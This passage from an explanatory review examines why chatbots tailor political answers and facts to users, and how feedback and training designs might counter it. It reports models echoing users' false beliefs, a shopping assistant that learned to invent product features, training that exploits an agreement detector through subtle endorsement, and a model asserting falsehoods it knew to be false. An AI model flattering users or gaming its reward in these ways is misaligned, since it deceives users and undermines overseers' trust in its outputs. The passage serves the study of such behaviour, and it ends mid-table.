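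Alternatively, the model may be interpreting the prompt as a request to play a role. It could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as asking for a conservative Republican's view. If so, its answers should shift a lot when the prompt explicitly labels the user's politics and only a little when those politics emerge in passing. This explanation fits Kimi's behaviour well, since Kimi followed the label even when the user's own opinion contradicted it. The prompt in that experiment also told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with the background described, which is close to an instruction to adapt.

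Törnberg and Schimmel accept that role-taking contributes but doubt that it is the whole explanation. They point out that the models predicted a Democratic answer would be welcome even when the prompt had no label, and that the models with the strongest lean moved most, whereas a model committed to its positions should move less. Neither argument is decisive. A model's ability to predict what a person wants to hear doesn't prove that it acts on the prediction, and a model that simply follows the label must also shift more to reach a conservative position if it starts further left. The conversations without labels are better evidence, because GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT adjusted their answers to users who had never asked for a conservative or a liberal perspective.

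A third possible source of tailoring is memory and personalisation features, which store details about a user and add them to later prompts. If these features were the source, tailoring should appear only in products that have them and increase as the system learns more about the user. Jain and colleagues found that tailoring did increase with what a model could infer about a student's politics. In a separate test on personal advice, they measured how often models found no fault with users who were in the wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a short profile distilled from the student's history raised this rate by 45 percentage points, while adding the full history raised it by 12.

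However, Törnberg and Schimmel obtained their large shifts from single questions sent to models with no stored memory and no added instructions, so memory can't have created the tendency. Memory probably supplies the clue to a user's politics, so that someone who mentioned voting Republican in March gets a tailored answer in June without having said anything political in that conversation.

If company policy explains tailoring, then tailoring should vary between companies, topics and versions of the same product. Timoneda found all three kinds of variation. To test whether the systems could adapt, the study included conversations about pineapple on pizza, and every system moved readily towards the user's taste. The same systems mostly kept their positions on climate change, and all of them condemned Nazism to a user sympathetic to it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is the developer's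 choice, not a limit on what the model can do.

The most suggestive comparison is between two versions of Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 seldom took a position on abortion, but when it did, it agreed with the user, whether liberal or conservative. By July, Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but gave liberals answers near or below the middle of the scale. Counting refusals as neutral nearly hides this change, because the two versions' averages are then 5.1 and 4.7. Ratings from a broad mix of users who each reward their own side should produce tailoring in both directions, so Grok 4.3's pattern needs further explanation. xAI's leaders have said they want a less progressive chatbot, but as Timoneda notes, nobody outside the company can tell whether it intended this change.

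Policy and preference training overlap as explanations, though, because companies carry out their policies partly through the guidelines they give raters and the responses they design reward models to favour. The pizza result could also have arisen without any deliberate decision about politics, if raters like agreement about food and accuracy about the climate. That possibility fits Timoneda's report that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main public statement on political answers specifies how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

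Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause of mirrored opinions, and nobody has shown how much it contributes to tailored facts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that finding the cause would require comparing copies of a model from successive stages of training. This comparison would show when tailoring increases, but not whether raters' political preferences were the reason, since several things change at each stage.

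### Testing the reward model directly

A more direct experiment would test the reward model used to train the chatbot. Researchers would choose factual questions that partisans often get wrong and write one true and one false answer to each, matched for length and warmth. They would place each question and its two answers after several short conversations that differ only in the user's party, and the reward model would score both answers each time. Since nothing else changes, any change in the gap between the two scores must come from the user's party.

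For a falsehood that suits Republicans, the quantity to calculate is

party effect = [r(false) − r(true)] for a Republican user − [r(false) − r(true)] for a Democratic user

where r is the reward. Subtracting within each conversation matters because a reward model might score everything higher after a friendly remark about one party, which would have no effect on which answer training favours. The effect is zero if the reward model ignores the user's party. A positive effect means that it gives the falsehood relatively more credit when the falsehood is congenial. Researchers would need falsehoods that suit Democrats as well, to check that they hadn't merely found a reward model that handles one party's questions badly.

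A positive party effect wouldn't by itself mean that training spreads falsehoods. Suppose the reward model scores the false answer 1.0 below the true one for Republicans and 1.4 below it for Democrats, and the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time to both. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues describe, optimisation at β = 1 would reduce that rate to about 14% for Republicans and 10% for Democrats. The model would have learned to tailor its facts to the user's party, but it would also have become more truthful to both. Training would make the false answer more common if the reward model scored it above the true one for the party it suits, so the researchers should report the two gaps as well as the difference between them.

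Researchers should also vary the user's beliefs separately from the user's party. Some Republicans know that unemployment fell under a Democratic president, and a reward model might favour answers that deny this for every Republican or only for those who have said they believe the falsehood. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, recommend a similar separation based on an economic model of an AI adviser. In the model, political distortion matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions. They show that varying the two independently can reveal how much the advice responds to the facts, even if researchers can't alter the facts.

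A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may have absorbed partisan associations from text before it was trained on any ratings. To check for this, researchers could fit two reward models from the same starting point, one to users' ratings of political answers and the other to ratings of answers about cooking or software. If both showed the same party effect, the associations probably came from the text. If only the one fitted to political ratings showed it, users' preferences would be the more likely source. In that case, a third reward model fitted to independent raters' judgements of the same political answers could test whether it matters that users rate replies to their own questions.

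## Feedback designs that change who judges and what they are asked

Optimisation can magnify a bias in the reward but, as Shapira and colleagues point out, it doesn't create one. In preference training, the bias comes largely from people's judgements, so developers could try to change those judgements. People reward congenial claims because they enjoy hearing that they were right, want to support their side, or believe the claims are true. The last reason is the hardest to address, because raters who reward claims they believe are already doing what the developer asked.

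### Asking what is true and paying for the answer

Developers usually ask raters which response is better, so raters can reward warmth, confidence or a welcome conclusion. In the *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) experiments, people overwhelmingly preferred a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. If developers also asked whether each response was true, a rater could rate an answer blaming the president as more satisfying and still mark it false.

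Raters who are careless, or who know the truth and side with their party anyway, need a reason to stop. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest mixing "golden questions" into annotators' ordinary work. These are comparisons for which the developer already has a reliable answer, and annotators who match enough of those answers earn a bonus. In one version of their model, the chance that an annotator picks a particular response is

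θ × p + (1 − θ) × ½

where θ is how often the annotator pays attention and p is the chance of picking that response when paying attention. The rest of the time, the annotator picks at random. The bonus should raise θ.

If attentive annotators pick the correction about unemployment 80% of the time, raising effort θ from 0.5 to 1 increases the correction's share from 65% to 80%. But partisans who sincerely believe that unemployment rose might pick the correction only 40% of the time when paying attention. For them, the same increase in effort lowers its share from 45% to 40%.

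Payment can also change p. In the headline experiments, it led people to accept more true stories that suited the other party but hardly fewer false ones that suited their own. Paying raters for accuracy should therefore reduce displays of party loyalty and some of the preference for pleasant answers, but it should not correct most sincere errors.

Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to decide what counts as accurate. Golden questions need highly certain answers and have to look like ordinary questions. The unemployment question qualifies because there is an official figure, but many political questions don't. If the golden questions avoid disputed topics, a partisan can earn every bonus and still favour their party's answers elsewhere. If they include disputed topics, the developer has to choose an authority, such as a panel of fact-checkers, and raters who distrust that authority can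 still earn the bonus by guessing its answers.

The model would then learn the authority's answer and give it to everyone. That would discourage political tailoring, but any slant in the authority's judgements would become fixed in the model. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help choose their golden questions. If that reward model already favoured agreement, the developer could end up paying annotators to agree with users.

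Checking is also expensive. In their theory, the company's shortfall from an ideal contract shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Quadrupling the golden questions from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall by only a little over half.

### Raters who did not write the prompt

A developer can also stop the user from being the judge, by giving the responses to independent raters.

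Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset hardly favoured agreeable responses, while Chatbot Arena's users clearly did. This difference may not come from having people judge answers to questions they didn't write, because many Community Alignment annotators were judging answers to their own questions. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that the dataset mixes prompts written in advance with prompts that annotators wrote themselves after being told to raise something important to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead that people in a study about diverse values judge responses with those values in mind. Comparing the two kinds of prompt within the dataset would be a simple first test of the conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people giving feedback also wrote the prompts, although people's own prompts are probably also more personal.

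Independent raters still have political biases, and recruiting equal numbers from each party cancels those biases only if they are equally strong. If Democrats pick their side's answer 70% of the time and Republicans pick theirs 55% of the time, the Democratic answer wins 57.5% of comparisons in an evenly split pool. The biases also have to cancel on each topic, since a pool that is balanced overall can still favor one side on guns or vaccines.

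If raters' opposing political biases cancelled out perfectly, neither the true answer nor the false one would have an advantage. The reward model would learn to prefer the true one only if some raters also cared whether it was true.

Mixing raters from different parties also doesn't stop them from siding with the user out of kindness. To prevent that, a developer could hide the user's politics from the rater. The model would still answer "Why did unemployment go up so much?", but the rater would see "What happened to unemployment?" and wouldn't know which answer the user hoped for. This rater couldn't judge whether the response corrected the user tactfully, however, so someone else would have to see the original prompt and rate the tone.

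Developers can also reintroduce kindness as a criterion through the instructions they give judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with AI judges. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They then had Claude write a grading guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

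They then trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide that favoured the opposite value. Models trained with the original guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. These effects are modest even though the values were chosen to produce them, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, human raters also work from written guidelines, and guidelines that favour supportive answers without mentioning false premises may well lead them to reward inappropriate agreement too.

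### Sources, experts and the choice on offer

Someone who wrongly but sincerely believes that unemployment rose may change their mind after looking it up. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an experiment in which American crowd workers used a search engine to judge statements by American and Australian politicians. Their judgements were useful for separating true statements from false ones once the researchers merged neighbouring points on the rating scale. But the workers agreed little with one another, and their backgrounds affected how objectively they judged. Access to sources seems to help with ignorance more than with partisanship, and it makes every rating slower.

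Experts should make even fewer honest mistakes. Han and colleagues report that when Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions, it used a separate reward model for helpfulness that learned from expert annotators' comparisons. But a labour economist can be as partisan as anyone else. Experts are also too scarce to judge more than a small share of political conversations, and a developer who relies on them has to decide who counts as one. That decision hardly matters for a question like the unemployment rate, but the choice of economists could determine the answer on how immigration affects wages.

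Even a well-informed rater can't choose a correction if both candidate responses accept the user's false premise. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with values. Four responses sampled in the usual way for an everyday prompt included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Developers could use the same method to make it more likely that each set contains a good correction.

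### Scoring agreement across political lines

Instead of trying to make raters less partisan, a developer can estimate how partisan they are and correct for it. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title, introduced the algorithm, which predicts each rating as

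rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of votes alone, so it doesn't need data on anyone's party. X shows a note publicly only if its quality score is high enough, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.40.

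In the following made-up example, a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The baseline is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1.

| | Note liked by the left | Note liked by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
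| All raters who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The note liked by the left has the higher approval rate but half the quality score. For a left-wing rater, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for a right-wing rater it gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. The shared viewpoint explains most of the approval, so that approval adds little to the note's quality score.

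The real algorithm also penalises large values, so a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With raters' viewpoints held fixed, that would reduce the two quality scores to about 0.18 and 0.41, and only the note liked by both sides would appear. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, which makes the algorithm even more likely to attribute support to politics. One more favourable rating from a like-minded person can lower a note's score. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a further safeguard, which withholds notes whose viewpoint score is 0.5 or more from the centre.

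This design can work against all three reasons for rewarding congenial claims (pleasure, loyalty and honest error), because the formula attributes left-wing raters' support for a note to viewpoint if right-wing raters don't share it. But raters on both sides may be kind to the user, and the formula would then count that kindness as quality. So developers who scored chatbot answers this way would still need to hide from raters what the user wanted to hear.

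A system that requires agreement across viewpoints can still flag one party more than the other. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025) found that raters across viewpoints agreed that posts were misleading 2.3 times as often for Republicans' posts as for Democrats'. Evidently, people sometimes endorse a correction that hurts their own side.

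### Why partisan raters can be useful

Any system like this needs willing raters, and the most willing tend to be partisan. Martel, Allen and colleagues argue in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that this can be an advantage. They reason that people flag false posts because they want to be accurate, and flag posts that favor the other side because they are partisan. Someone with both motives should be most eager to flag posts that are false and favor the other side.

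In one study, 2,380 Americans were shown 80 headlines and asked to flag the false ones and explain why. Almost a third flagged nothing. Participants were divided into two halves by political motivation, measured by their hostility to the other party, the strength of their opinions and their political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, compared with 5,305 from the less motivated half. The more motivated half's flags favoured their own party more but were also more accurate, with 77% on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the other half.

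Data from the first months of Community Notes in 2021 supported the same conclusion. Politically extreme users wrote twice as many flags as moderate users on tweets that professional fact-checkers had also assessed. The fact-checkers agreed with about 79% of the flags from each group. Excluding the extreme users would have removed two-thirds of the correct flags without making the remaining flags more accurate.

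For chatbots, this suggests sending answers that suit one party to raters from the other, who have more reason to catch a congenial falsehood than users rating their own conversations do. But flaggers choose their targets, and partisans who pick out the other side's worst posts will often be right. Raters who have to judge every answer can't be selective, and may reject true ones that suit the other party. Participants in the survey were also told to flag only falsehoods, and neither study manipulated motives. Martel and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to exclude partisans from a system that rewards accuracy, but it doesn't justify relying on partisanship alone.

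### Training on cross-party scores

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using these scores to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. The developer would combine these predictions into an expected quality score, i_n, and train the language model to write notes that score higher.

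X has since put something close to this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Grok that its developers trained further on Community Notes data, using what people had found helpful. Another customised Grok model rejects drafts that it predicts are unlikely to earn a "helpful" verdict. In June 2026, the system containing these models wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed publicly, while using only 22% of the ratings. People still make the final decision on every note.

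The think tank R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* also found that AI notes did well, with 18.0% rated "helpful" over seven months, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Models can clearly learn to write political corrections that people on both sides accept. It is less clear how much the training contributed, because X's system also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. The task also differs from a chat, because a note corrects someone else's post in public, while a chatbot has to contradict the person it is talking to.

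Cross-party scoring also needs far more ratings than most preference data contain. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes haven't reached that number. A developer usually has one judgement per comparison and can't show private chats to strangers. Predicting the ratings, as Li and colleagues suggest, avoids both problems, but the language model can then exploit the predictor's mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong.

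A more basic problem is that both sides can agree on something false. If people in both parties overestimate how much the government spends on foreign aid, an answer that repeats the error will please everyone and get a high quality score. A true answer can also please only one side. Suppose the president's admirers approve of an answer saying that unemployment fell, and critics reject it. If they split just as sharply the other way over an answer saying that it rose, the two answers will have opposite viewpoint scores and the same quality score. X would show neither as a Community Note, but a chatbot has to say something, and the highest score might go to an answer that says the figures are disputed.

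Li and colleagues expect models to drift into a bland, inoffensive style for similar reasons, and suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. Those rewards might make the writing livelier, but they wouldn't help with the unemployment figures. Cross-party scores are most useful where partisans disagree at first but accept good evidence, and least useful where one party has settled on a falsehood.

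### Judging after the outcome

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice may be happy with the advice only until the television arrives. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise it by creating false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen the outcome. Because waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes harmful, the paper uses a language model to simulate them. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so even if it is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misdescribing the product.

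The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with another language model simulating the customers. The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
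| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, so a survey of immediate satisfaction would not have identified the dishonest one. Hindsight corrects honest mistakes because the buyer learns what happened, and the buyer's disappointment offsets the pleasure of hearing good news. The benefit carried over only slightly to a general test of sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

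Political beliefs rarely have an outcome of this kind. A user who wrongly believes that unemployment rose under a president can believe it for life without losing anything. If enough people share the belief to change the government, the consequences arrive years later, affect everyone and have many other causes. Partisans will disagree about the consequences too. Hindsight feedback might work well for exceptions such as false claims about vaccines, voting deadlines or who qualifies for a benefit, which can directly harm the people who believe them.

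For most political facts, the nearest substitute is to show users the evidence, such as the official unemployment figures, and ask them to rate the answer again. This would be easy to try, but it again checks the answer against a reference, so it works only when the developer has a reference answer and the user is willing to believe it.

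## Feedback designs that change the reward or the training

Even with better raters and better questions, ratings may favour answers that accept a user's false belief. A developer can then correct the reward before optimising it, train the model to ignore the user's politics, or reward something other than approval.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response endorses a user's false belief:

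corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

A is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so a model loses nothing by agreeing with a user who is right. A large λ would discourage agreement strongly, but it would also pull the model away from whatever else the reward had taught it. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for the smallest λ that stops training from making agreement more common than it was in the starting model. They prove that it is

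λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement even without a penalty, and the formula gives none.

In the earlier unemployment example, the reward for every agreeing answer was 0.405 higher than for every correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.405β), so λ is 0.405 for any β. With that penalty, both kinds of answer have the same reward, so training doesn't change the odds of agreement, and the model accepts the false premise 30% of the time, the same as before training. Without the penalty, it accepted the premise 76% of the time at β = 5.

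When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. If one agreeing answer in ten is so crude that raters almost never choose it, the formula sets the penalty at zero for very weak optimisation, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. A developer who sets the penalty early and then trains for longer could find it too small. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt also takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. That keeps agreement from rising on average, though it can still rise on some topics.

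The formula only returns a model to its behavior before preference training. Yang and colleagues found that some models already side with users at that point, so the formula would not remove that tendency. A larger penalty would reduce agreement further. In the example, with β = 1, a λ of 1.405 would cut it from 30% to about 14%. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce general helpfulness, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty.

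An earlier experiment suggests that penalties of this kind work. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, to detect sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 responses. The task was to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As the number of candidates grew, the comments depended more on the user's opinion when selected by the ordinary reward, and less when selected by the corrected one. The probe also detected sycophantic answers to political quiz questions that weren't in its training data. However, the experiment didn't test falsehoods, because neither the comments on poems nor the quiz opinions have a correct answer.

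A developer who wanted to use the penalty on political facts would have to know which beliefs are false. An official table is enough to check a claim about the unemployment rate, but checking thousands of prompts a day would require another model or a team of fact-checkers, and their mistakes could favour one party. If they recognised most Republican falsehoods but missed half of the Democratic ones, the model being trained would learn to correct Republicans more often than Democrats. Penalising all agreement would avoid the need to identify false beliefs, but it would teach the model to disagree with users who are right.

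The other difficulty is that the agreement detector may miss subtle agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often convey a stance through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality, and that optimisation may exploit a detector's errors. Suppose that in the example 20% of the starting model's answers accept the premise bluntly and another 10% do so subtly, perhaps by listing job losses without stating that the rate rose. The detector catches only the blunt ones. With a penalty of 0.405 and β = 5, blunt agreement falls to 12%, but subtle agreement rises to 46%. Total agreement therefore rises from 30% to 58%, while the developer's measurements show a fall from 20% to 12%.

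### Giving every user the same facts

A developer can also tackle political tailoring directly, by training the model to give the same factual answer whatever politics the user states.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, took public language tasks with known answers and added user opinions unrelated to which answer was correct. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches a model, without any ratings, that a user's opinion doesn't indicate what is true. But this training may not generalize well. Papadatos and Freedman report that it reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research and did not reduce it on questions about politics and philosophy.

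Newer work trains on the model's own answers instead of known ones. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a remark to the question such as "I like answer A", where A was wrong. They trained the model to give its original answer to the altered question. In a second version, they trained its internal activations on the altered question to match those on the plain one. They compared both methods with direct preference optimisation, using the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the altered question as the rejected one.

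The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that a user had suggested, on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Before | Trained on its own answers | Trained on its own activations | Trained on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

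The gains were large for the two smaller models and modest for Gemini, which had less room to improve. Training on preference pairs made Gemini worse, even though the better answer was always the preferred one. Using fresh answers also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

A political version would be easy to build. The plain question might be "What happened to unemployment during the president's term?", and the altered versions would come from an admirer of the president, a critic, and a user who asks why unemployment went up so much. Unlike the agreement penalty, this method requires no list of false beliefs, because it uses the model's answer to the plain question as the target.

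Consistency training can also spread errors in the model's answer to the plain question. If a model wrongly tells people who ask the plain question that unemployment rose, the training will teach it to tell everyone so, including the admirers it used to give the right figure. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes good behaviour on the plain question. They say the method of Wei and colleagues differs partly because it doesn't enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong. On opinion questions, consistency training could also spread a fixed slant. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned towards Democratic answers when given no information about the user, so matching the plain answer would give conservatives that lean too.

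Copying the plain answer word for word would also remove differences that users need. Someone who asks why unemployment went up when it went down needs the correction, and probably an explanation of why the period may have felt worse, while someone who asks what happened needs only the figure. A model should still respond to requests for the best conservative argument on taxes or for an explanation a teenager could follow. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes a workable distinction for ChatGPT's personal settings, which let users change how the chatbot communicates facts without changing the facts. Developers could apply the same distinction in training by comparing the factual claims in two answers and leaving the wording free. That would require a reliable way of extracting claims, and it still wouldn't stop a model from choosing different true facts for different users.

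The training examples also need to include users who are right. In Irpan and colleagues' examples, the user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model could succeed by learning to distrust whatever the user believes. Including correct suggestions would guard against that and let developers check for it, since a model that had learned to distrust users would start to reject them.

### Rewarding principles, rubrics and accuracy

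Developers can also stop using approval as the reward. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, which the company has used since early 2024 to encourage political even-handedness. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that are closer to a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. If training applied that trait faithfully, mirroring a user's politics would earn no extra reward.

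But principles can conflict. Another trait is that Claude should present objective data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset". This is sensible in a conversation about abortion, but with the user who thinks unemployment rose, it could encourage a correction so tactful that the user misses it. Anthropic separately lists factual accuracy among its aims for political conversations, but what a model learns depends on how the reward weighs accuracy against this trait, and the published traits don't specify that.

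A rubric makes the weighing explicit by splitting the judgement into items. For the unemployment question, a developer might give three points for stating that the rate fell from 6% to 5%, one for explaining why people may have felt otherwise and one for a respectful tone. A congenial falsehood could then earn at most two points out of five. But somebody has to write the items, and a general rubric for political answers can't contain the right figure for every question.

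Checking answers against sources fills that gap. A program could identify the factual claims in a response, look up the official figures and subtract a penalty for each claim that contradicts them. This works like the agreement penalty but doesn't need a detector of agreement, because a false claim receives the same penalty whether or not the user believes it. In the running example, any penalty above 0.405 would make the correction score higher than the falsehood. The check would also catch mistakes that the model makes with all users.

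A source check can only penalize claims that can be looked up. A model might learn to write "many families saw jobs disappear" instead of a checkable claim about the rate of job losses, or to select true facts that suit the user. The developer also has to choose the sources, which can be as contentious as choosing expert raters. Even exact checks don't necessarily improve behaviour they don't test. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions came during training on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code.

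Companies may combine any of these designs with human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers still help improve the models by choosing between responses, so written principles have supplemented but not fully replaced human preferences.

### What the companies' political tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias and report improvement. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A language model grader checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether responses acknowledge the other side.

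In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The audit found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. In its own small test, graders from outside Anthropic judged Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

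A score of 99% is good evidence against a fixed slant in how willingly a model helps each side, but much weaker evidence against tailoring. A model that agreed warmly with everybody would also treat both halves of each pair equally well. None of the three criteria measures whether a claim is true. For example, a pair might consist of a request for an essay on why unemployment rose under a president and a request for one on why it fell. If unemployment fell, a model that pointed out the false premise in the first request might lose marks for treating the sides differently, while a model that wrote two equally persuasive essays could get full marks.

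OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing for tailoring. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of a question on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. A model that flattered both camps would score badly because amplifying the user's view counts as bias.

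OpenAI found that the GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its previous models. The worst scores among those earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias was rare on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias, partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

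OpenAI built the test for training as well as measurement, so its five criteria may shape future rewards. They don't include accuracy. The first criterion exempts factual disagreement, so a model shouldn't lose points for politely correcting a user, but it gains none for being right. A model could accept a false unemployment figure in calm, balanced language without clearly failing any of the five.

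Most people who bring political questions to a chatbot seem to need accuracy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed a week of conversations and found that only about 0.01% of those in the US asked Claude whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, around 10% of conversations touched on politics, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. A model's honesty can also change independently of its even-handedness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer's instructions asked for them and it judged the harm to be low.

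Both companies could fill the gap by adding questions that have official answers but that partisans often get wrong. They could ask each question in the voice of each party and score truth separately from tone. A model that treats the parties fairly would correct each side's falsehoods at the same rate, even if one side had more of them.

### Judges that learned from people

Most of these designs rely on a language model to apply the principles, score the rubric or grade the test. That model has usually been through preference training too, and may have learned to favor agreement from the same kind of ratings it is supposed to replace. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues examined were trained on human comparisons and often scored agreement above correction. Those models work without a written rubric, so a language model with clear instructions may judge better.

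An AI judge can make the bias stronger. If people prefer the answer that agrees with them in 60% of pairs, a reward model that learns this preference exactly will score that answer slightly higher in every pair. If a developer then uses the model to pick the winners, the agreeing answer will win 100% of the time in the new preference data.

Comparing judges with one another is a poor way to check for bias they share. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders. But judges that learned from similar human preferences could agree because they have the same bias. The two models also differed in some of their judgements. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.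 A model trained against such a judge could learn to avoid requests while seeming helpful.

A better check, suggested earlier for reward models, is to change only the user's party or stated belief and see whether the judge's verdict on the facts changes. Developers can also hide the user's politics from the judge that scores accuracy, as they could from human raters.

The table compares the designs by the problem each one addresses.

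| Design | Falsehood | Tailoring | Fixed slant | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, on false beliefs | No | Training favours agreement that the detector misses |
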